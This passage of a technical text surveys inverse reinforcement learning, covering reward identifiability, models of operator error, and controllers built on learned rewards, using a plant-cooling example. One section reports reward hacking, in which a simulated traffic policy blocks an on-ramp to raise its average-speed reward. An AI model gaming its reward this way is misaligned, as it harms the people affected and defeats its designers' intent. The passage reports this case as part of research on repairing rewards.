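The first log gives 0.9*h* − *c* = 0.8. If the operator cools 48% of the time with the vent, the second log gives 0.45*h* − *c* = −0.1. Solving the two equations gives *h* = 2 and *c* = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for two soft operators who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. If the two decision problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both operators, up to an added constant. If no reward fits both, that is a sign that the operators do not share one.

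A difference in discount factor alone can be enough to identify the costs. An operator with the same costs but a discount factor of 0.5 would cool half the time, which gives 0.5*h* − *c* = 0 and again leads to a penalty of 2 for a hot hour and a cost of 1 for cooling. But logs don't record discount factors. If the analyst believed the second operator's discount factor was 0.7, the same behaviour would lead to a penalty of 4 and a cost of 2.8.

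A deadline can provide the same evidence with only one operator and one machine. Suppose the operator of the example plant doesn't care what happens after a shift ends. Cooling in the last hour then brings no later benefit, so a soft operator does it only 27% of the time, from which the analyst can infer that *c* is 1. The analyst can then infer *h* from the 69% rate in the hour before. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, prove that this works for many processes if the reward stays the same throughout and the analyst knows how much the final state matters. The second condition is hard to meet in practice because most operators care about the state in which they hand over a plant.

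Even when two logs identify the reward in principle, small errors in the observed choice rates can change the estimate a lot. With a weak vent, for example, waiting might still lead to heat 95% of the time, and the operator would cool 67% of the time instead of 69%. An error of one percentage point in the 67%, which is typical after three months of hourly decisions, would change the estimated penalty for a hot hour from 2 to about 1 or 3. With the original vent, the same error would change the estimate by only about 0.1.

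### When sites and seasons differ enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check because it refers to every possible pair of value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action *a*, write the transition probabilities at each site as a square table, *P*¹ₐ and *P*²ₐ, with one row and one column per state. Put two tables side by side,

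[ *I* − γ₁*P*¹ₐ   *I* − γ₂*P*²ₐ ]

where *I* is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2*S* − 1, where *S* is the number of states.

For the example plant, the matrix has four columns, and its rank must be 3. Logs from before and after the vent meet this condition. Logs from two identical plants run by operators with the same discount factor give a rank of only 2, however many shifts they cover. If only the discount factors differ, a simpler test is to subtract every other action's transition table from the first action's, stack the differences, and check that their rank is *S* − 1.

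Logs from several sites therefore help if the same action has different effects at different sites, for example because one has a stronger cooler. Logs from several seasons help if the season changes what the actions do. But Rolland and colleagues prove that full identification is impossible, with any number of operators, if the state includes a variable that no action affects, such as the weather. An operator who dislikes rain cannot prevent it, so no decision reveals the dislike. This part of the ambiguity is harmless wherever the operator cannot control the weather.

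Rolland and colleagues tested these results in simulation. Their program recovered the reward up to a constant from experts in two versions of a 100-cell grid, where moves went astray 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. It could not do so when a changing wind pushed the agent. Once the program had data from experts in four wind patterns, further experts added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy trained on it under a new wind pattern matched the one trained on the true reward.

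The wind test shows that planning for a third site does not require fully identifying the reward. Two logs are enough if a log from the third site would not narrow down the reward any further. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank test for this condition.

Limiting the form of the reward also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changed independently of those decisions, two logs could not identify an unrestricted reward because the rank was 552 and identification required 799. Under the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same logs identified the weights exactly. An analyst of a real plant would have to list the right quantities for this to work.

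In practice, analysts estimate the transition probabilities from data, which makes the rank test unreliable. Small random errors make dependent columns look independent, so two identical plants could appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the estimated matrix to be a minimum distance from failing the test, and this minimum rises with the error in the estimated probabilities.

### Ambiguity that matters for one purpose and not another

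*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines ambiguity relative to how someone will use the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also give the same result in that use, such as the same controller.

The ambiguity in a soft operator's log is harmless for a controller that will run the same machine with the same discount factor, because all the rewards that fit the log rank every policy in the same order. A perfectly consistent operator's log usually determines only which policies are best, not how the others rank. That ranking could matter if the controller cannot follow the best policy, for example because its cooler can run only half the time.

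The same ambiguity is harmful if the analyst wants to explain the operator's motives, even on the original machine, because disliking heat and enjoying cooling are different motives. It is also harmful if a controller will run a changed machine. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned from either kind of log is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies if the dynamics change at all. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

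They also identify an ambiguity that arises when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. In the plant with the vent, a penalty of 1 for every wait has the same average as a penalty of 2 for each wait that leads to heat. The two penalties are therefore indistinguishable in a log from that plant, but their averages would differ if the vent wore out.

Comparing reward functions number by number would be misleading, because shaping and rescaling can change every number without changing behaviour. The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this. Mone and colleagues used it to check the rewards learned by CoMI-IRL. EPIC (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) replaces each reward with a standard version in which potentials cancel. It then computes the correlation between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions, which removes differences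 in scale and added constants. The distance is

√( (1 − correlation) / 2 )

EPIC does not use the machine's dynamics, so the distance depends on which transitions are sampled. If the sample for the example plant contains every combination of state, action and next state equally often, including impossible ones such as cooling that leads to heat, the distance between the true reward and the cooling-lover's reward is 0.86. If the sample contains only transitions that can happen, the distance is 0. A large EPIC distance therefore does not always mean that a log from the machine could separate the two rewards.

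Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances, STARC metrics, that do use the dynamics. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy π, and compute its value function under each reward.
2. Replace each reward with *r*(*s*, *a*) − *V*^π(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*^π(*s′*), which removes any potential.
3. Scale the results to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them.

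If π is constant cooling in the original plant, the second step turns the true reward into the cooling-lover's reward, so the distance is 0. With the vent, the true reward becomes 0 for cooling and 0.1 for waiting, while the cooling-lover's reward stays at 0 and −0.8. After scaling, the two rewards point in opposite directions, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

Skalse and Abate prove that the worst case reaches this maximum after any change in the dynamics, however small, because potentials can be arbitrarily large. With the weak vent, the rewards that fit the original log still favour cooling if their hot-hour penalty is below about 17.8, and only those with larger penalties favour waiting. An analyst who can rule out these larger penalties can therefore still conclude that cooling is better, despite the theorem's worst case.

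### How fast estimates converge, and to what

Learning programs usually return a single reward from the feasible set, so they need an extra rule to choose it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square over the operator's decisions. Their method first estimates the policy, as in behavioural cloning, and then finds the potential that minimises this average for the implied rewards.

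In the example plant, this rule gives a penalty of 0.40 for a hot hour and a bonus of 0.44 for cooling, plus a constant. The true values are penalties of 2 for a hot hour and 1 for cooling. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.40 and 0.44. Belomestny and colleagues state that they estimate a representative of the feasible set, which may not be the operator's own reward.

The speed depends on how many readings describe the state, *d*, and on how smoothly the action values vary with them, *b*. With *N* recorded decisions, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to

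*N*^(−2*b*/(2*b* + *d*))

With *b* = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data for two readings and 64 times as much for 20. Decisions close together in time also provide less information, because they are not independent. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on *N* by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof holds even if the correct potential is known in advance, so a large set of readings slows learning even without ambiguity.

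Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a faster convergence rate by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For tasks of fixed length, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the typical error. Earlier bounds on the mismatch between the learned policy and the operator's behaviour shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, and the new analysis improves this to 1/*n*. If no set of weights describes the operator exactly, the estimate converges at the same rate to the weights that fit best.

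The guarantee measures errors by how much they worsen the fit, so it assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour. The three-hour shifts at the example plant violate this assumption when the final temperature counts, because they reveal only the difference between the two weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis can leave out changes that don't affect behaviour. If it does, the estimated difference would approach its true value of 1, given enough shifts from an operator who follows the soft policy for the true costs.

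### Why an encoder does not remove the ambiguity

An encoder computes its vectors from the log, so it cannot distinguish reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source.

An encoding can make the answer look unique by limiting which rewards a program can express. If an encoder for the example plant keeps only the number of cooling hours, the program can fit only a reward for cooling, and it finds a bonus of 0.8. If the encoder keeps only the number of hot hours, the program finds a penalty of 0.89 for heat and none for cooling. Both answers are wrong, even though they fit the log perfectly.

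Encodings might still help an analyst find periods when the machine behaved differently, which could serve as a second log. The analyst could also learn more by asking the operator which is better, a normal hour with cooling or a normal hour with waiting. If people judge by total reward, an operator with the true costs would choose waiting 73% of the time, and a cooling-lover would choose cooling 69% of the time. But if people judge by regret, as Hejna and colleagues assume, both would choose cooling 69% of the time, because shaping leaves regret unchanged.

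## Noisy, biased and inexpert decisions

The estimates of the example plant's costs so far assume that the analyst knows how reliably the operator acts on them. But real operators make random slips, such as misreading a gauge. They can also have a systematic bias, such as giving too little weight to later consequences, and they may lack the skill to see or carry out the best action. A log that pools several operators can also look inconsistent because the operators want different things.

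These causes can all leave the same record. Suppose the log shows cooling in 60% of hours, whatever the temperature, and the electricity bill shows that an hour of cooling costs 1. Each row of the table explains the log completely:

| Explanation | How the operator decides | Penalty for a hot hour |
|---|---|---|
| Milder dislike of heat | As in the earlier examples | 1.56 |
| Random slips | Half as consistently as in the earlier examples | 2 |
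| Short-sightedness | With a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 2 |
| Mistaken belief | Expecting waiting to lead to heat only 78% of the time | 2 |
| Disagreement | Two operators each work half the hours | 3 for one, 0.43 for the other |

More records would not always help. Choices in this plant depend only on the product of the discount factor and the penalty, so the mild and the short-sighted operators would both cool 43% of the time once engineers fitted the vent. Decisions can also look like errors when the log omits information the operator used, as in the example of doctors who responded to an unrecorded blood pressure.

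### Random slips and the Boltzmann rule

The usual model of random slips is the Boltzmann rule, which adds the rationality parameter, β, to the action model from the Bayesian example:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp( β*Q*(*s*, *a*) ) / Σ exp( β*Q*(*s*, *a′*) ), summing over the actions *a′* available in *s*

*Q* is the optimal action value. At β = 0 the operator chooses at random, and as β grows the operator comes closer to always taking the best action. Maximum causal entropy models use soft action values instead, but the two rules give the same probabilities in the example plant.

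With the true costs, cooling is worth 0.8 more than waiting in both states, so the probability of cooling is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8β)):

| β | Probability of cooling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 98% |

Only the product of β and the gap matters, so doubling β while halving all the costs has no effect on the observed decisions. Analysts therefore often set β to 1, so that any difference in consistency appears as a difference in the size of the costs.

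This is safe until something else fixes the scale. Suppose an operator cools 98% of the time, and the analyst knows from the electricity bill that cooling costs 1. The penalty for a hot hour must then be 5.6 if β = 1, or 2 if β = 5. Cooling is better in the original plant with either penalty, but with the vent, cooling is better by 1.5 under the first and waiting is better by 0.1 under the second. The analyst could determine both β and the penalty using records from before and after the vent was added.

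The rule also assumes that large mistakes are rare. At β = 1, an operator with two options picks one that is worse by 0.8 about 31% of the time, but one that is worse by 5 less than 1% of the time. This describes slips reasonably well, but a biased operator may make the same large mistake every time. Under the rule, the only explanation for this is that the operator wanted the result.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

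The obvious remedy is to infer the operator's biases from the log along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns aims into actions, so it includes the operator's skill, habits and biases.
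2. Watching the operator reveals at most the policy. An analyst who already knew what the operator would do in every state could learn nothing more by watching.
3. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the logged behaviour. The log alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward does not help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any combination can be.
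5. The combination that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

If the operator of the example plant always cools, three absurd explanations fit this behavior. The operator may want nothing and cool out of habit, enjoy cooling and never look ahead, or hate cooling and always choose the action they hate most.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. A program can compute the policy from any such pair in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd explanation needs only a few lines beyond the policy, so it is close to this minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an operator who is trying to prevent heat from one who is trying to cause it and always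 fails, even if the measure also counts the program's running time.

The fifth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable planner has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for deciding which ones are. The conclusion hardly depends on this step, because the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true planner and reward. A more technical weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true planner and reward, so the result holds only for languages without such shortcuts.

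Records from other machines can often remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping, but they cannot remove the ambiguity between an operator's reward and planner, because a wrong reward paired with a suitable planner can explain the new behaviour too.

### Assumptions that can separate them

People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are not learned from observation. A weak one is that operators do better than chance at achieving their own aims. This excludes the operator who hates cooling but always cools, but not the one who enjoys cooling, and it does not determine which row of the first table is right.

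Psychology can supply stronger assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite IRL methods that account for people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework for such models. In this framework, a planner takes parameters such as costs, a discount factor and beliefs about the process, and produces behaviour. The analyst fixes some parameters as a standard and estimates the rest. The paper's main example separates how a person interprets observations from how the person then chooses, so it can represent biased beliefs as well as poor choices.

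For instance, if a company fixed the example plant's costs at 2 and 1 and β at 1, a log with 60% cooling would imply a discount factor of 0.7 for the operator. That value describes how the operator differs from the company's standard, but it is not evidence that the operator shares the company's costs.

The analyst could also start from episodes where the operator's aim is known. A trainer could announce the penalties in a simulator drill, measure how the operator departs from the best policy, and use that pattern of mistakes to interpret the log. This assumes that people behave in drills as they do at work. Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases in roughly this way in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties. Alternatively, a supervisor could pick out shifts that went well, and the analyst would treat them as nearly optimal.

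Other kinds of feedback help because their errors differ from those in logged decisions. The interview with Dow's planner, for example, revealed two errors in the learned objective. But interpreting answers also requires a model of how people give them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. The player may want to win and be relying on the odds, or may want to lose to flatter an opponent whose confident play suggests an even better hand. The player makes the same call either way, but considers different information. A control room that recorded which displays operators checked before acting would have a little evidence of this kind.

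### What a wrong model of the operator costs

No model of human decisions is exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) find that the distortion can be severe in the worst case but is milder in more typical cases. They measure model error by the KL divergence between the operator's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

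They prove that in the worst case, when actions are continuous (such as valve settings), a real operator can be arbitrarily close to the model in every state and the squared error in the reward's parameters can still exceed half its largest possible value. To prove this, they construct an operator who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the log, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

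The optimistic result is

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*k*) × average divergence in the states the operator visits

where *k* is a positive constant. It requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

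They also derive an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. For the short-sighted operator, who uses 0.7 instead of 0.9, the bound is 80, while the actual divergence is about 0.02. The bound shows that small errors in the discount factor have small effects on behaviour, but it is far too loose to use as an estimate.

Hong and colleagues then tested simulated biases in small grids and in a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown reward parameter was the landing pad's position. They also cloned a policy from ten people's attempts at the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players, the error in the estimated position shrank without sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but the game had only one reward parameter to learn, and the researchers had assumed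 that a single reward fitted best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Boltzmann model tolerates errors much better than a model of perfect optimality, and maximum causal entropy falls somewhere in between. Skalse and Abate set out the full conditions in their longer paper on identifiability:

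- A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error at all.
- The Boltzmann model still finds the best policies if the real operator takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.
- The Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly only if β is the only thing wrong with it. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model and its own consistency parameter.
- None of the three tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small.

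The last result holds for the discount factor because of potential shaping, whose terms cancel only if the discount factor is right. If hot hours have a potential of 1,000 and normal hours have a potential of zero, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor leaves 10 units of reward attached to every action that leads to a hot hour. The result holds for the transition probabilities because rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and two such rewards can have the same average under one set of probabilities but different averages under another. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can have drastic effects, but the proof uses rewards so close to zero that the operator barely prefers any action over another, and they consider such rewards unlikely.

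Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare rewards number by number, although very different numbers can describe the same preferences. They also object that the log-concavity condition is left largely unexamined. Skalse and Abate's own guarantees must hold for every possible reward, including ones an engineer would dismiss. In the example plant, an analyst who knows that cooling costs 1 can exclude the large potentials. If that analyst sees 69% cooling and assumes a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9, the estimated penalty for a hot hour is 2.05 instead of 2, and a controller would still correctly wait after engineers fitted the vent. The decision changes only if the assumed discount factor is below 0.81. Outside knowledge of the costs therefore protects against small errors in the model, but not large ones.

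### When a known bias helps

A bias can even make an operator's aims easier to infer, if the analyst knows what it is. Suppose two perfectly consistent operators differ in the penalty they assign to a hot hour, which is 2 for the first and 3 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, both cool every hour, so their logs are identical. If both are short-sighted and use 0.4, cooling is worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds 2.5, so the first always waits and the second always cools. But an analyst who assumed 0.9 would conclude that the first operator hardly minds heat.

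Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, they lowered the discount factor to represent short-sightedness and raised the probability of good outcomes to represent optimism. They then simulated people with each bias in 20 small random decision problems and gave the correct model of the bias to a program that does exact Bayesian inference. Every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

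The same effect appeared in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned far ahead always merged into the gap between two other cars. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward, out of 1.39 nats | Similarity of estimated and true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
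| 5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.35 |

When the program assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann rule, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess, made before it had any data on their behaviour. Modelling the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often worked better than the Boltzmann rule. This suggests that an analyst should first find out which biases operators have and worry less about their exact strength. However, all these people were simulated, and each had a single bias of a known form. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, but few plant managers would allow this outside a simulator.

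### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond the best one

Some methods use differences in the quality of demonstrations instead of modelling the cause of each mistake. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one, T-REX, which learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Policies from ordinary IRL tend to repeat the demonstrators' failings because the reward is chosen to make the demonstrations nearly optimal.

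Suppose a supervisor ranks three days at the example plant from worst to best, and the days had 12, 8 and 4 hot hours respectively. A reward that falls with each hot hour explains the ranking and also predicts that a day with no hot hours would be better than any in the log.

T-REX trains a neural reward function with the Bradley–Terry model so that higher-ranked trajectories get higher total rewards. It compares short random segments to get enough training examples from a few demonstrations, and assumes that the segment from the better trajectory is better. Some of these labels are wrong, because an operator can make poor decisions for part of a shift that is good overall.

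Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forwards. They saved policies at many points early in training and ranked one run from each by its true reward. The smallest sets contained only the worst 9 or 12 runs. The reward network learned from 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments, and reinforcement learning then trained a new policy on the learned reward. Across these robots and a set of Atari games, the new policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a learner had produced them. In a plant, the equivalent might be a trainee's shifts ranked by date.

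The method fails when the ranking is misleading or the trend does not continue. A supervisor who shares the operators' bias will rank their shifts with that bias, and a trainee may pick up bad habits over time. Even when the ranking is correct, the learned reward can extrapolate the trend too far. If the ranked days all had too much heat, the reward may favour preventing heat no matter how much energy that takes, when the operators would accept some heat to save energy. The set-based method SARA offers some protection against occasional wrong labels.

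D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published in 2020, creates the ranking automatically by cloning the demonstrator's policy, adding increasing amounts of random noise, and ranking the noisier behaviour lower. This ranking is sensible if the demonstrator does better than chance, but a strong bias can make it backwards. In the example plant, a short-sighted operator with a discount factor of 0.4 and a β of 5 cools only 27% of the time. Adding random actions brings the rate closer to 50%, which is better under the true costs, but D-REX would rank it as worse and learn to prefer waiting.

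### Estimating each operator's skill

When a log identifies the operators, a program can fit one reward for all of them and a separate β for each. It maximises

Σ log π(*a* | *s*; *r*, βᵢ), summing over every decision by every operator *i*

In 2025, Beliaev and Pedarsani proposed a version of IRL that uses estimates of each operator's expertise, following earlier work on imitation. If a veteran cools 98% of the time and a trainee 69%, the veteran's β is five times as high. An operator who acts at random gets a β of zero and has no effect on the inferred reward.

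However, β measures how consistently an operator acts, and an operator can consistently make the same mistake. Suppose half the logged decisions come from the short-sighted operator who cools 27% of the time, and half from one who looks ahead and cools 69% of the time. If β cannot be negative, no single reward can fit both operators, because one mostly waits and the other mostly cools. The short-sighted operator's rate is further from 50%, so the best fit has a reward that favours waiting and a β of zero for the operator with the better judgement.

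The method also assumes that all operators have the same preferences. If the second operator disliked heat more than the first, the program would treat the disagreement as incompetence. A supervisor could check for this by asking both operators to explain the shifts where they differ.

### Combining limits from imperfect operators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that avoids modelling how mistakes arise. For each operator, the analyst specifies a limit on how far the operator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The program finds every reward consistent with each operator's limit, then keeps only those consistent with all the limits.

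In the example plant, the shortfall can be an average loss per hour, which is the share of wrong choices multiplied by the gap between the two action values. Suppose cooling costs 1 and the analyst declares limits slightly above each operator's true loss:

| Operator | Share of cooling | Declared limit on hourly loss | Possible penalties for a hot hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 98% | 0.02 | 1.09 to 2.35 |
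| Erratic | 69% | 0.30 | 0.63 to 2.19 |
| Short-sighted | 27% | 0.60 | 0 to 2.02 |
| All three together | | | 1.09 to 2.02 |

With the vent, cooling is better than waiting only if the penalty exceeds 2.22. The steady operator's log alone is not enough to decide between them, but the three operators' logs together show that waiting is better. The worst operator's log gives the tightest upper limit on the penalty, because a larger penalty would mean that so much waiting did more harm than the analyst thinks possible.

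Kim and colleagues prove that adding an operator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, as long as the declared limits are correct. The set comes close to the right one if some mixture of the operators behaves almost optimally. It can also come close when every operator is poor, if each seriously wrong reward would break at least one operator's limit. Many rewards may remain, so the program picks the one that most favours the operators over a baseline policy the analyst believes is worse, such as random actions.

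Their main test was a simulated grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, some of which offered shortcuts. In the first series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the second, each knew only one portal, and a different one. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
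|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their detours. But the researchers gave every demonstrator the same β, so they did not compare the new method with methods that estimate expertise. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the new method preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators.

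The demonstrators in these tests were ignorant of different things, so together they covered the whole task. The method also depends on the declared limits. If a manager believed that the short-sighted operator lost at most 0.1 an hour, the possible penalties would run from 0.70 to 1.26, which excludes the true value of 2. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but if every operator makes the same mistake, a manager may not be able to tell from the log that the limits have become too tight.

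### When every operator makes the same mistake

A bias that all operators share is the hardest to detect, because comparing operators cannot reveal it. Suppose engineers fit the vent without telling the operators, who all keep cooling 69% of the time. An analyst who knows about the vent and looks only at the new log would estimate a penalty of 4 for a hot hour. A controller based on that estimate would always cool, even though waiting would better serve the operators' real preferences. Because the operators all behave alike, the analyst would estimate equal expertise for each and see no sign of the bias.

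When the newer log is compared with the older one, no single penalty fits both periods, given that cooling is known to cost 1. Operators with stable costs who knew about the vent should have cooled less after the change. The analyst still has to work out whether the operators' costs, beliefs or habits explain the mismatch. The simplest test would be to ask the operators how often they expect waiting to lead to a hot hour.

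## Building a controller from the inferred preferences

An error in a preference model causes harm only when something acts on it, and the harm depends on how a controller uses the model. Engineers can train a new policy on the learned reward alone, add it to an existing reward, maximise it in a controller that repeatedly re-plans, or use it to rank options for a person.

### Four uses and the errors they let through

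Suppose the example plant has a third action, an emergency purge, which makes the next hour normal but wastes material worth 6. Operators almost never purge, so the log has almost no evidence about purges. A neural reward learns the right penalties for heat and cooling but happens to score a purge at +0.5 instead of −6.

When the learned reward is the only reward, engineers freeze it and train a new policy on it, usually in a simulator. In this case the policy purges every hour, which earns a learned total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 but a true total of −60, compared with −10 for constant cooling. Every error in the learned reward can affect the policy, because training uses no other information about what is desirable.

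If engineers instead add the learned reward as a bonus to a task reward that already includes the waste, the same failure occurs only if the bonus is more than 5 higher for purging than for cooling. But adding rewards can count the same concern twice. If both rewards subtract 1 for an hour of cooling, the total penalty of 2 exceeds the discounted loss of 1.8 that cooling prevents, so the policy always waits. Engineers can avoid this by holding the task reward fixed during learning, so that the learned reward covers only what the task reward omits.

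Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn an addition of this kind. In one of their simulators, the hand-written reward was the average speed of traffic, and the trained policy used self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
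2. Pair its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and ask which of each pair is better.
3. Fit a correction to the answers. Penalties keep it near zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and on the better trajectory of pairs that it ranked wrongly.
4. Add the correction to the original reward.

The correction therefore mainly lowers rewards that were too high. In three of the four simulators, the reference policy was cloned from demonstrations or past decisions, and an operator's log could supply such data. The method's final performance matched or beat that of every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, although all the answers were generated by a formula based on the true reward.

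Model predictive control (MPC) uses the learned function as its objective. At every step, the controller predicts the results of possible action sequences over a short horizon, finds the best-scoring sequence that respects a set of limits, carries out its first action, and plans again. If an engineer sets a limit that forbids purges, the wrong score for purging has no effect.

The short horizon also causes an error. With the plant's true costs and a one-hour horizon, the controller never cools, because the benefit comes an hour later. With the reward of the operator who simply likes cooling, it always cools. The two rewards are equivalent for a policy trained over the long run, so the ambiguity between them is harmless there, but it changes what this controller does. A two-hour horizon is long enough for the true costs to work. More generally, engineers can add an estimate of the long-run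 value of each plan's final state.

A ranking shown to a person should include that long-run value too, or it will put waiting above cooling. The person can reject an absurd suggestion, such as an hourly purge, and may know about a worn part that the log omits. Subtler errors, such as a slightly wrong balance between heat and electricity, are harder to catch. If the display shows only the top three options, the person never sees a good option ranked fourth.

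### Why known limits belong in constraints

If operators have always respected a pressure limit, the log has no evidence of how bad exceeding it would be, so the learned penalty is largely a guess. Even a large penalty can be outweighed. For example, saving 6 an hour for ever has a discounted value of 60, which exceeds a one-time penalty of 50. A constraint rules out exceeding the limit, however large the saving. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues recommend constraints for known requirements in Arctic navigation, partly because people can then audit the resulting advice.

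Enforcing a limit still depends on the model that predicts whether a plan will break it, and engineers need a fallback because sometimes no plan satisfies every limit. The learning program should be given the same limits. Otherwise it may infer a preference when the operator was following a rule, as happened with the simulated planner who never made more than five products at a facility.

### Learning a predictive controller's objective from choices

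In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learn an MPC cost from pairwise choices. They use the Bradley–Terry model with a learned cost, *C*, in place of the reward, so the model predicts that people usually choose the lower-cost trajectory. Because *C* scores one trajectory at a time, the controller can minimise it directly. The dynamics and the limits remain separate from *C*.

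The test system had three objects joined by springs, and the controller had to bring them to rest by pushing the outer two. The researchers simulated 50 trajectories and used formulas to choose between pairs of them. In the first test, the formula picked the trajectory with the lower hidden cost. Both this cost and *C* were quadratic. With 1,000 comparisons, the controller's average hidden cost was only 1.3% above that of a controller given the hidden cost itself. With 20 comparisons it was 36% above, and with random costs it was 83% above. The learned weights often looked quite different from the hidden ones, so good control here is weak evidence of what the person cared about.

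In the second test, the formula preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner and broke ties in favour of a lower peak force. No quadratic cost expresses that exactly. The researchers also removed the limit of 1 on each force:

| Comparisons | Choices predicted correctly | Median steps to settle | Longest | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random costs) | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
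| 20 | 90.6% | 16 | Over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

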